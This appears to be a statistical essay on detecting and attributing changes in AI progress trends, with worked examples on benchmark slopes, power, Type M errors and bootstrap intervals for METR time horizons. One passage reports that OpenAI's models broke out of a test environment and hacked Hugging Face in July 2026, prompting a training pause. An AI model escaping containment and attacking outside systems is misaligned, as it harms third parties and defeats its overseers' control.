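The multiplier of 2.8 assumes that the analyst knows *σ*. In practice the analyst estimates it from the same few releases, which requires a higher threshold from Student's *t* distribution. With 20 releases and four fitted coefficients, 16 degrees of freedom remain. The threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.12 standard errors, and the one-year minimum from 4.9 to 5.3 points. With four releases after the event, the six-month minimum rises from 11.4 to 12.5 points. Both minimums assume equal scatter before and after the event. Without that assumption, the analyst would have to estimate the new scatter from four releases around a line with two coefficients, which leaves two degrees of freedom and a threshold of about 4.3 standard errors.

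The second problem is autocorrelation, which means that errors close together in time resemble each other. A laboratory that has found a good training recipe may stay above the trend for several releases, and models released around the same time are tested on many of the same benchmarks. Autocorrelation makes it more likely that a run of high scores will occur by chance at the end of the period and look like a steeper slope. If the correlation between successive errors is 0.5, the one-year minimum in the invented example rises to 6.9 points, and an analyst who ignored the correlation would find a change in about 16% of series that had none, instead of 5%.

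Daily series are an extreme case. The 636 days from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 include only 13 record scores. Carrying each record forward until the next one gives 636 observations, so the simple formula would make the standard error about seven times too small.

If every shock is permanent, a longer record reduces the error much less. With 8 releases a year, each adding a lasting shock of 1.5 points, the standard error of the growth rate is about 4.2 points after one year and 3.0 after two. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of time, rather than to time to the power 1.5.

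Epoch AI's data include too few models to show how serious the problem of correlated errors is. Around the reasoning trend, the correlation between one model's error and the next is about 0.03. But with only 13 models, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.28, so the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

The third problem arises when the break date is unknown, because searching across dates raises the threshold for significance. If the threshold rose to 3 standard errors, for example, the multiplier would be 3.84.

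| Case | Minimum detectable change after one year | Share of the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Known scatter, independent errors, known date | 4.9 | 33% |
| Estimated scatter | 5.3 | 35% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between successive errors | 6.9 | 46% |
| Searched date, threshold of 3 standard errors | 6.8 | 45% |
| Correlated errors and a searched date | 9.4 | 63% |

### A simulated acceleration

Ho and colleagues reached a more hopeful result by simulation. They created artificial models whose progress suddenly became two, four or eight times as fast, then measured how long their method took to detect the acceleration. When all models accelerated and noise was at its baseline level, the method detected a doubling within two to three months.

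The typical settings in their appendix are 600 models at random dates over ten years and 30 benchmarks, whose difficulty keeps rising at the old pace after the acceleration. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and only scores between 5% and 95% count. The method estimates capabilities from these scores and looks for a break mainly among the frontier models.

The noise in each model's capability has a standard deviation of 0.05 units, or about five weeks of progress at the historical pace of 0.55 units a year. Noise of 1.5 points, at a pace of 15 points a year, is also about five weeks of progress. The invented example and the simulation therefore assume similar noise for each model, so something else must explain the difference in their results.

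Much of the simulation's ability to detect the acceleration probably comes from the number of models. It has 60 a year, all scattered closely around a single trend. In reality, most releases are well below the frontier, and reasoning models have set about seven or eight records a year. A doubling is also a large change, which the invented study would detect within six months even with four releases. The published formula also includes random noise only before the acceleration. Unless that is a notation error, the later models lie exactly on the new line, which makes the change easier to detect.

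The method's false-alarm rate of 38% also makes detection easier. If a one-sided test allowed that many false alarms, an estimate would need to be only about 0.3 standard errors above zero to count as a detection. In the invented example, this would lower the smallest change detectable after six months from 11.4 points to 4.7, slightly below the minimum for an ordinary test after a year.

In the simulations, raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. This closely matches the algebra. Since the standard error falls with time to the power 1.5, an eightfold increase in noise should make detection take 8<sup>2/3</sup> = 4 times as long. The match may be partly luck, because the formula also predicts that a fourfold acceleration should show up about twice as fast as a doubling, whereas the size of the acceleration made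 little difference in the simulations, which Ho and colleagues call surprising. Limiting the acceleration to a quarter of the models also made detection slower.

The simulations use independent, normally distributed errors. One test on the real errors did not reject a normal distribution, but three others did. Ho and colleagues call their detection method ad hoc and suggest using ideas from sequential testing, which deals with repeated tests on growing data. Sequential testing would suit AI well because people redraw the trend after every major release. Testing an average at the 5% level five times, at equal intervals as the data accumulate, gives a false alarm about 14% of the time.

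### What a two-week pause would look like

Policy events are often much smaller than these detection limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Suppose the pause had cost two full weeks of progress. At 15 points a year, the loss would be 15 × 14/365 = 0.58 points. Every later model would arrive two weeks late, so the new trend would run parallel to the old one and 0.58 points below it. This is a level shift, and an analyst who somehow knew the old trend exactly could estimate it by averaging how far later models fall below that trend. The average of *n* releases has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*, so 80% power requires

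*n* = (2.8 × 1.5 / 0.58)² ≈ 52

Collecting that many releases at eight a year would take more than six years. With the smaller scatter and slightly slower pace of the actual reasoning trend, about 35 releases would be needed, which would still take more than four years.

But nobody knows the old trend exactly. In the invented example, the analyst estimates the old level from 12 releases, which leaves a standard error of at least 1.5/√12 = 0.43 points. Even if unlimited later releases showed the slope and the new level exactly, the smallest detectable loss would be 2.8 × 0.43 = 1.2 points, or about four weeks of progress. A two-week loss would not be reliably detectable however long the analyst waited. Waiting for years also means assuming that nothing else changed the trend in the meantime.

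The real loss was probably less than two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that only some parts of training stopped. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that smaller-scale work continued after the two weeks under stricter controls, and that a large reinforcement learning run restarted only on 28 August. Some work therefore lost less than two weeks and some lost more. Staff may also have used the time for other research, and OpenAI could make up part of the delay later. Other laboratories kept training, and if one of them set a record that OpenAI missed, the frontier series would show even less of the loss.

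A second pause followed soon afterwards. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training of OpenAI's most capable models resumed on 1 October. Together the pauses lasted about 25 days. If they had delayed progress by their full length, the loss would be about 1.0 point, still below the 1.2-point limit. The second pause could also have delayed almost any model that the first one delayed, so it would be hard to separate the two effects using the scores. OpenAI's internal training schedules would be a much better measure of the delay than any public index.

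### Why significant results from weak studies are too large

A weak study usually misses a real effect and tends to exaggerate any it finds. Suppose the true change in the invented series is 3 points a year, a 20% acceleration. One year after the event, the standard error is 1.76, so only estimates of at least 1.96 × 1.76 = 3.5 points count as significant. Even a correct estimate of 3 points would not be statistically significant.

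| True change of 3 points a year | After 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 11% | 40% |
| Smallest significant estimate | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Average significant estimate | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Exaggeration | 3.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Significant estimates with the wrong sign | 3% | Under 0.1% |

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call an exaggerated effect size a Type M (magnitude) error and an estimate with the wrong sign a Type S (sign) error. With 80% power, statistically significant estimates exaggerate the effect by only about 12% on average. Exaggeration becomes serious when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs become a real danger below about 10%.

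One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a published study that found a statistically significant 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Political scientists know that voting intentions change little during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as a generous guess at the true effect. If the effect were that size, the study would have only 6% power. A significant estimate would be, on average, 9.7 times as large as the true effect, and it would have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

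Gelman (2017) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to pay too much. A similar selection probably affects claims about AI progress. Many people look at the charts after each release, and they are more likely to post about a sharp bend than a straight line. The first reported size of an acceleration is therefore likely to be too high, even if the acceleration is real.

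The guess at the true effect has to come from outside the study. If it came from the study's own estimate, a large overestimate would make the study appear to have high statistical power. Published estimates can also be too high if researchers mostly publish significant results, but for AI there is little else to go on. The best-known estimate is of the apparent doubling of pace in 2024, which people study because it was unusually large. An analyst who treated it as a typical effect of a new training method would plan studies too small to detect most such effects. Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a range of plausible values when nobody knows the right one.

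A later reply, *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, argues that these two error rates are useful for teaching but help less with designing and interpreting studies. It recommends reporting the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would be significant, or correcting the estimate for bias. The critical effect size is practical here because it doesn't require a guess about the true effect. In the table, the critical effect size after six months is 8.0 points a year. A reader who considers an acceleration of more than 50% unlikely would therefore find any significant result from that study hard to believe.

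### Why a null result is weak evidence

Suppose that after six months the analyst estimates that progress has sped up by 1 point a year, with a standard error of 4.1. The 95% interval runs from −7 to 9, so progress may have slowed by almost half or accelerated by 60%. "No significant change" would cover both possibilities, which is why Epoch AI was cautious about finding no break in WeirdML V2.

Calculating a study's power afterwards from its own estimate only restates the p-value. A result exactly at the 5% threshold gives a power of about 50%, whatever the sample size. Dziak, Dierker and Abar (2018), in *The Interpretation of Statistical Power after the Data have been Gathered*, call such figures logically invalid and misleading. Any null result will appear to come from a study with low power, so the calculation can be used to excuse any failed prediction.

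A claim that an event had no important effect requires a definition of "important" and an interval that excludes effects of that size. Suppose changes of less than 3 points a year, or 20% of the old pace, are too small to matter. The study supports the claim only if the whole interval lies between −3 and 3. If the true change is zero, the study has an 80% chance of getting such an interval when the standard error is about 0.93. The invented series reaches that precision two years and 16 releases after the event. Six months after the event, the interval would be about 16 points wide, which is too wide to fit inside that 6-point range.

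## Bootstrap and jackknife intervals for small samples of models

The usual standard error of a slope assumes that the errors around the line are independent and equally large. The jackknife and the bootstrap rely less on such formulas. They repeat the calculation on many slightly altered versions of the data and use the spread of the results to judge the uncertainty. A computer can do this for almost any statistic, including those with no known formula for the standard error. But both methods treat the observed models as a fair sample of the models that laboratories might have released, which is a strong assumption when there are only a handful.

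### Leaving out one model at a time

Suppose an analyst has *n* models and wants the standard error of a statistic *θ̂*, such as the slope of a trend. The jackknife works as follows:

1. Compute *θ̂* from all *n* models.
2. Leave out model *i*, recompute the statistic from the other *n* − 1 and call the result *θ*(*i*).
3. Put the model back and do the same for each of the others.
4. With *θ̄* for the average of the *n* results, compute

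SE = √[ ((*n* − 1)/*n*) · Σ(*θ*(*i*) − *θ̄*)² ]

An ordinary variance would divide the sum by *n* − 1 instead of multiplying it by (*n* − 1)/*n*. The jackknife needs the larger factor because any two of these reduced samples share almost all their models, so their results lie much closer together than results from fresh samples would. For a plain average, leaving out the value *y*ᵢ lowers the result by (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)/(*n* − 1), and putting this into the formula gives exactly the usual standard error of an average.

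In the next table, we apply the method to five time horizons that METR published in January 2026. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) lists the release dates. The horizons are in base-2 logarithms, so one unit is one doubling and the slope is the number of doublings a year.

| Model left out | Release date | Horizon, minutes | Slope without it, doublings a year |
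|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 2.69 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 3.35 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 101 | 3.04 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 2.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 3.74 |

The slope fitted to all five models is 3.10 doublings a year, or one every 118 days. The leave-one-out slopes average 3.16 and their squared deviations add up to 0.649, so the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.649) = 0.72. With four degrees of freedom, Student's *t* distribution gives a multiplier of 2.78 and a 95% interval of 1.1 to 5.1 doublings a year, which is a doubling time of 72 to about 330 days. That range includes both METR's long-run trend of one doubling every 196 days and its trend since 2024 of one every 89 days, so these five models aren't enough to distinguish between the two.

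More than half of the jackknife variance comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which is furthest from the average release date. The usual formula for the standard error of a slope gives only 0.53, with an interval of 1.4 to 4.8. By convention, the jackknife interval uses four degrees of freedom, one less than the number of models. A more cautious analyst would use three because a line has two coefficients, and the jackknife interval would then widen to 0.8 to 5.4.

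The horizons have changed since January. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that a correction on 3 March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. If it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left the other four models' horizons unchanged, the slope would fall from 3.1 to 2.7. This would hardly alter the conclusion because the interval is so wide.

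The range of leave-one-out results, here 2.7 to 3.7, shows how much the estimate depends on any single model, but readers sometimes mistake it for a confidence interval. The jackknife standard error is √(*n* − 1) times the standard deviation of those results, so it is twice that standard deviation for five models and four times for seventeen. A conclusion can therefore hold when any one model is removed and still fail in a new sample. Likewise, Epoch AI's check on its ranking of curves shows whether a single model determines which curve ranks first, but doesn't give the probability that this curve is right.

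### Drawing models with replacement

The bootstrap replaces deletion with random drawing:

1. Draw *n* models at random from the *n* observed ones, putting each back before the next draw. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Recompute the statistic from the drawn models.
3. Repeat both steps thousands of times.
4. Take the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, or cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% and use what remains as a 95% interval. This second choice is the percentile interval.

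One draw from the five models might contain Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 once each, o3 twice and Claude Opus 4 not at all. The slope fitted to this draw is 2.91 doublings a year.

With five models, the bootstrap can draw only 126 different samples, since there are (2*n* − 1)!/(*n*!(*n* − 1)!) ways to draw *n* items from *n* with replacement, ignoring order. Five of these samples contain one model five times and give no slope. Another 40 contain just two different models. If those two are o3 and Claude Opus 4, the horizon appears to halve 2.6 times a year, and if they are Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, it appears to double 7.2 times a year. Running the bootstrap 10,000 times only repeats the same 126 samples. With thirteen models, there are about 5.2 million.

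With a set this small, we can list every possible bootstrap sample and weight each by its probability. This gives an exact 95% percentile interval of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings a year, about half as wide as the jackknife interval.

| Method | 95% interval, doublings a year | Includes the 196-day trend (1.9 a year)? |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 2.3 to 4.2 | No |
| Usual formula, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.4 to 4.8 | Yes |
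| Jackknife, 4 degrees of freedom | 1.1 to 5.1 | Yes |

An analyst who used the percentile bootstrap would conclude that progress in 2025 was significantly faster than the long-run trend. The other two methods, applied to the same five numbers, wouldn't support that conclusion.

The percentile interval is too narrow for two reasons. The bootstrap treats the observed scatter as the true scatter, although a fitted line always lies closer to its own data than the true line does. It also ignores the uncertainty in the estimated scatter, which the *t* distribution accounts for. For a plain average of five normally distributed values, a nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true value only about 85% of the time, compared with about 93% for twenty values.

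A better version, the bootstrap-*t*, computes a *t* statistic in each sample and uses the spread of those statistics to set the multiplier on the standard error. It works well with a few dozen observations. With five it breaks down, because some samples contain only two distinct models, and a line through two points fits perfectly and has a standard error of zero. Another option is to keep the release dates fixed and resample only the errors around the fitted line. Every sample then covers the full period, but the analyst must assume that errors are equally large for early and late models.

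### Which units to redraw

A model's score comes from many attempts at many tasks, so an analyst can resample models, tasks or attempts. The choice determines what kind of uncertainty the interval measures.

| Unit redrawn | Uncertainty the interval covers |
|---|---|
| Attempts at a task | A repeat of the same test on the same tasks |
| Tasks | Other tasks of the same kinds |
| Task families | Other kinds of task |
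| Benchmarks | An index built from other benchmarks |
| Models | Other releases scattered around the same trend |
| Laboratories | Other laboratories with their own run of releases |

In most cases, the right unit to resample is the largest one whose members share errors. Tasks in one family often need the same skill, so a model that fails one will probably fail the others. Resampling these tasks individually would count a single weakness as several independent pieces of evidence and make the interval too narrow.

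When METR replaced Vivaria, the software in which it ran its tests, with another program called Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. The Vivaria interval, 4.2 to 18.1 minutes, includes both estimates. That interval allows for the variation a new set of tasks would bring, so it is far too wide for comparing the two programs on the same tasks. When METR compared the results task by task, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria.

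A bootstrap interval can also be too narrow. *WeirdML Time Horizons* computes horizons from the WeirdML coding benchmark, using a language model's estimates of how long each task would take a human. It gives GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.6 to 24.1 hours from resampling tasks. METR's January interval for GPT-5 is about 2 to 8 hours. The two intervals don't overlap because neither includes the uncertainty from the choice of benchmark or the method of estimating human times. The doubling times are much closer, at 4.8 months on WeirdML and about 4.3 months in METR's data since 2023.

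### Error in a score and uncertainty about a trend

METR's own intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws several levels in turn. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it together with the time horizon. To get the horizon itself, METR assumes that a model's success rate falls with the length of the task along an S-shaped curve:

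success rate = σ( β × (ln *h* − ln *t*) )

Here *t* is the time a skilled human needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The bootstrap then has these steps:

1. Draw task families with replacement. The current set has about 80, with 1 to 20 tasks each.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw from the model's attempts, of which there are usually eight.
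4. Recompute the weights, which reduce the influence of each task in a large family, and refit *h* and β.
5. Repeat, 10,000 times in the original study, and take the middle 95% of the horizons.

The interval for a single model can be very wide. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours. The upper side is wider because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR can't set an upper limit on a model's horizon without tasks that the model fails. Longer tasks help narrow the interval. After METR raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

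The trend is much more certain than any single model's time horizon. The January interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of more than four, while the interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, a factor of 1.5. This is partly because the trend averages over several models. Kwa and colleagues also point out that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, so a set that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon. If every horizon is double what it should be, every logarithm is too high by the same amount, and the slope and doubling time don't change.

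When each score has an error with standard deviation *σ* and the errors of any two models have correlation *ρ*, the standard error of the slope due to measurement is

SE = *σ*·√(1 − *ρ*) / √Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²

where *t*ᵢ is now a release date. A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves the standard error. The five models in the worked example are consistent with a lot of shared error. If the errors implied by METR's intervals were independent, they alone would give the slope a standard error of about 0.85 doublings a year, yet the scatter around the line suggests only 0.53. Five points can't prove much, of course.

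A bootstrap of the trend has to use the same drawn tasks for all models to preserve this correlation. As METR described it in March, the procedure runs separately for each model, which is fine for the interval on one model's horizon. But combining those separate draws into a trend would treat shared errors as independent and make the slope seem less certain than it is.

In long forecasts, an error in the slope shifts the predicted date far more than an error in the level. In Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation from o1 to a horizon of one working month, halving o1's horizon delays the date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

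Shared errors cancel only when they affect old and new models equally, and the mistake METR corrected in March affected them differently. The fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made all the fitted curves too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, so it exaggerated the slope of the trend over time. The bootstrap could not have revealed the problem because it refitted every sample with the same penalty.

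The January change of tasks also moved the horizon estimates of old and new models in opposite directions. They fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, barely inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR notes that this interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might give, whereas 155 of the 170 old tasks remained, some in revised form. The shift is rather large for a partial replacement. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which resampling the old tasks can't account for.

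These trend intervals also hold the list of models fixed. Kwa and colleagues did resample models in a separate sensitivity analysis. They said they had little confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025 because it rested on only seven models. METR's January update gives no interval for the 89-day doubling time since 2024.

### When models are not independent

The ordinary bootstrap draws each model independently, which breaks up runs of high or low errors. If neighbouring errors are similar, the resampled series contain too few of these runs and the interval is too narrow. Block resampling keeps neighbouring errors together. The analyst fits the trend, cuts the errors into blocks of consecutive observations, and draws blocks with replacement until the series is full again. The analyst then adds the drawn errors to the fitted line and refits the trend.

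Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence but leave fewer blocks to draw from. A rule of thumb sets the block length near the cube root of the number of observations. For the thirteen record-setting reasoning models, this gives blocks of two or three, so the whole history contains only five or six blocks. The rule is also risky for the daily series of the same records, where it gives blocks of about nine days. A new record came only every 53 days on average, so most blocks would contain one unchanging score.

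Models from the same laboratory form another dependent group, or cluster, because they share data, training methods and staff. A simple check is to leave out one laboratory at a time. In the worked example, the slope is 3.2 doublings a year without OpenAI's models and 2.7 without Anthropic's, so neither company alone produces the trend. The jackknife formula turns these two results into a standard error of only 0.29. But two clusters leave one degree of freedom, so the *t* multiplier is 12.7 and the interval runs from −0.6 to 6.8. Two similar results are very weak evidence of how a third laboratory would have done.

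The same leave-out approach works for tasks. METR tested several alternative curves by removing one task family at a time, refitting a model's curve and predicting its success on the missing family. A version with the same steepness for all models predicted best. METR also recomputed horizons without the publicly available tasks. Most changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of its high scores on a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

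Economists have a more elaborate method for clusters. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, studied tests on data with roughly five to thirty clusters, where standard methods find effects too often. One of their remedies, the wild cluster bootstrap, keeps every observation in place and changes only the signs of the errors. For a change of pace, with laboratories as clusters, it goes like this:

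1. Fit the trend with a break and compute the *t* statistic for the slope change, using a standard error that allows for dependence within each laboratory.
2. Refit the trend with the slope change forced to zero, and keep the fitted values and errors.
3. Toss a coin for each laboratory. On tails, reverse the signs of all that laboratory's errors.
4. Add the errors back to the fitted values, which creates an artificial history without a slope change, and compute the *t* statistic again.
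5. Repeat. The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose *t* statistic is at least as far from zero as the real one.

All of a laboratory's errors change sign together, which preserves any dependence among them. In simulations, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller could reduce false-alarm rates from about 10% to the intended 5%.

With few laboratories, however, there are few possible patterns of coin flips, only 2<sup>*G*</sup> for *G* laboratories. One pattern reproduces the observed data, and the opposite pattern gives a *t* statistic of the same size, so the p-value can never be below 2/2<sup>*G*</sup>.

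| Laboratories | Patterns of signs | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 |

A study of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could never reach the 5% threshold, however large the change. Some analysts replace the coin flip with a draw from six possible multipliers, which gives 216 patterns for three laboratories. This makes smaller p-values possible but adds no information about how laboratories differ. The method also becomes unreliable when the event affected only one laboratory, even with many others for comparison. It also assumes that laboratories are independent, which is doubtful given how quickly reasoning models spread.

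### Dates, records and other awkward statistics

The bootstrap works best for smooth statistics such as averages and slopes, where every observation has a little influence. The estimated date of a jump, however, depends on the few models released just before and after it. Any date between the last model before the jump and the first one after it fits equally well. When a bootstrap sample omits one of those two models, the gap widens, and the estimated date can shift within it. The spread of bootstrap dates therefore mostly reflects the spacing of releases in the samples. Even in large samples, the ordinary bootstrap gives the wrong distribution for a jump date.

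The jackknife also does badly here, since leaving out most of the models doesn't move the date at all.

A bend between two joined lines is less troublesome in large samples, but the sample of AI models is small. A bootstrap sample of Epoch AI's eighteen overall record-setters has a (17/18)<sup>18</sup>, or 36%, chance of omitting GPT-4, the only model before the fitted bend. Samples without GPT-4 contain no models from before 2024, so the fitted bend has to fall somewhere else.

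The bootstrap has a similar problem with records. The best score in a bootstrap sample can never be higher than the best score in the data, and in about 64% of samples of eighteen models the two are equal. The bootstrap therefore gives very little information about how high the record might have been if the laboratories' luck had been different.

One remedy for several of these cases is the *m*-out-of-*n* bootstrap, which draws fewer observations than the data contain. Gulyas, on a self-published project page, applies it to METR's data after replacing the S-shaped curve with one that can have any shape as long as success never rises with task length. The error of such a curve at a given point shrinks only with the cube root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes eight times as many tasks. The ordinary bootstrap is inconsistent for such curves. Gulyas sets *m* to *n*<sup>2/3</sup>, which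 for METR's 228 tasks would mean drawing 37 at a time.

Smaller samples vary more, so the analyst must scale the spread down to match the full sample. For this type of curve, the factor is (37/228)<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 0.55. The horizon doubles every 130 days with the flexible curve and every 121 days with METR's curve on the same 18 models. The method works much better with hundreds of tasks than with a dozen models. By the same rule, an analyst with thirteen models would draw five or six at a time, and one with five models would draw only three.

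### What the data do not contain

Resampling only reuses existing observations, so an error shared by all of them will appear in every resample. METR, for example, timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. It finds that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest times on the list are therefore likely to be overestimates.

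To estimate how noise in the task lengths affects the horizons, METR added more noise, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result suggests that correcting for the noise could lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. The published intervals do not include this error. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same data, estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Its author warns that the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the times humans take on the tasks as known.

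Resampling also cannot supply a kind of task or model that was never measured. METR's set has no task longer than 30 hours, so the 66-hour upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond that length. Resampling models released before September 2024 would never have produced a reasoning model. Kwa and colleagues' forecast for a one-month horizon had an 80% interval about two years wide, but it assumed that the trend would continue. The interval excludes what they considered the source of most of their real uncertainty, which was future changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work.

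New measurements can sometimes fill such a gap. Kwa and colleagues began with nine models from 2023 and 2024, only two of them from 2023, and the error bars on the trend were very wide. The estimated doubling time was about six months for all nine models, but three months for the 2024 models alone. The existing tasks took a human at least a minute, too long to measure earlier models. So the team wrote 66 shorter tasks, some of which take a person only a second or two, and used them to test GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which extended the series back to 2019.

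## Attributing a change of pace to a cause

Measuring a change of pace more precisely doesn't reveal what caused it. To get from "the trend broke at this date" to "this event broke it", an analyst needs four further premises:

- The analyst did not choose the date or the event after seeing the data.
- Nothing else that affects the outcome changed at about the same time.
- The event had no effect before its official date.
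- The measure kept the same meaning throughout.

Any of these can fail even when the break itself is beyond doubt.

### Reasoning models as a test case

Searching for a break date raises the threshold for significance, and searching for a cause creates a similar problem. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the 2024 break is seventeen months wide. If the field produces one notable release, method or policy a month, about seventeen candidates fall inside that interval before the release of o1-preview. An analyst who considers only the most famous event near the break has not ruled out the others.

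Reasoning models also combined more reinforcement learning with longer reasoning and more computation for each answer. An experiment could separate these changes by testing every combination on one model. Suppose it gave these invented index scores:

| | Short answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Old training | 130 | 131 |
| Reinforcement learning | 132 | 136 |

Reinforcement learning and long reasoning together add 6 points. If the analyst adds reinforcement learning first, it contributes 2 points and long reasoning contributes 4. In the opposite order, reinforcement learning contributes 5 and long reasoning 1. More data would not settle which split is right, because 3 of the 6 points appear only when both are present. An analyst can average over the two orders, which gives 3.5 for reinforcement learning and 2.5 for long reasoning, but that is a convention for sharing credit. The split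 still matters for forecasts, because a laboratory can't keep multiplying the computation behind each answer for long, whereas a better training method carries over to later models.

The timing across companies offers some evidence on the cause. A late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, points out that the 2024 acceleration was mostly in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show none in that year. Harder benchmarks or a general rise in spending should have affected both companies, so the cause was more likely something OpenAI had first, such as reasoning models. But Anthropic released its own reasoning model in February 2025, and its pace did not change until late that year. If reasoning models were the cause, a company must have needed to train them on a large scale before its pace changed, and outsiders can't easily tell when that happened.

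Release dates are also too late for some effects. A laboratory's researchers have a model for months before the public does, and they can use its outputs and the lessons from training it in other models. Suppose a new method raises the pace from 8 to 16 points a year, starting six months before the first public release. An analyst who compares growth after the release with average growth in the two years before it would get an earlier pace of (18 × 8 + 6 × 16)/24 = 10 points a year, and so a speed-up of 1.6 times instead of 2. Analysts commonly check for this by also estimating the effect in the months just before the event. If the outcome had already moved by then, either the date is wrong or something else was affecting it.

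Benchmark makers turned to reasoning-heavy tests around 2024, so what the index measures may have changed in the same year as its slope.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A newer claim is that AI speeds up its own development. This claim is harder to test against a date, because AI assistance grew over many months and has no single release date. In 2026 Anthropic let METR look for evidence inside the company. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

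In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems), the blogger thezvi quotes METR's findings at length. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, headcounts, code output, internal surveys and data on how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

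METR's main statistical finding is that Anthropic's models' scores on the AECI, the company's version of the ECI, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

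METR's overall judgement is a little more cautious than the AECI interval. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes this as the view of most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

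| Range for the speed-up | What the range allows for |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | Statistical error in the AECI growth rates |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Different ways of analysing the benchmarks |
| 1.3 to 3 | METR's overall judgement |

The statistical interval is narrower than the others because it leaves out uncertainty about the method. It extends further above the estimate than below it, as usually happens when the denominator of a ratio is uncertain. If the new pace is 29 points a year and the old one is 15, give or take 3, the ratio is 1.9, but it could be as low as 1.6 or as high as 2.4.

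If METR chose October 2025 as the break date because the chart bends there, the interval should be wider, for the reason Christiano's simulations demonstrated. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is probably a better guide to how much an outsider should trust the second digit of "1.9". A value of 1.1 would leave almost no acceleration to explain.

### A jump, a steeper line, or both

A one-time jump can also be mistaken for a change in slope when few models follow it. Anthropic fitted a line to its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and found steady growth of 13.6 AECI points a year. The released models fitted a straight line well for several months after October 2025, until Claude Mythos Preview, a much larger model from spring 2026, scored 5.8 points above it. Claude Opus 4.7 came out afterwards and scored only 1.0 point above the line.

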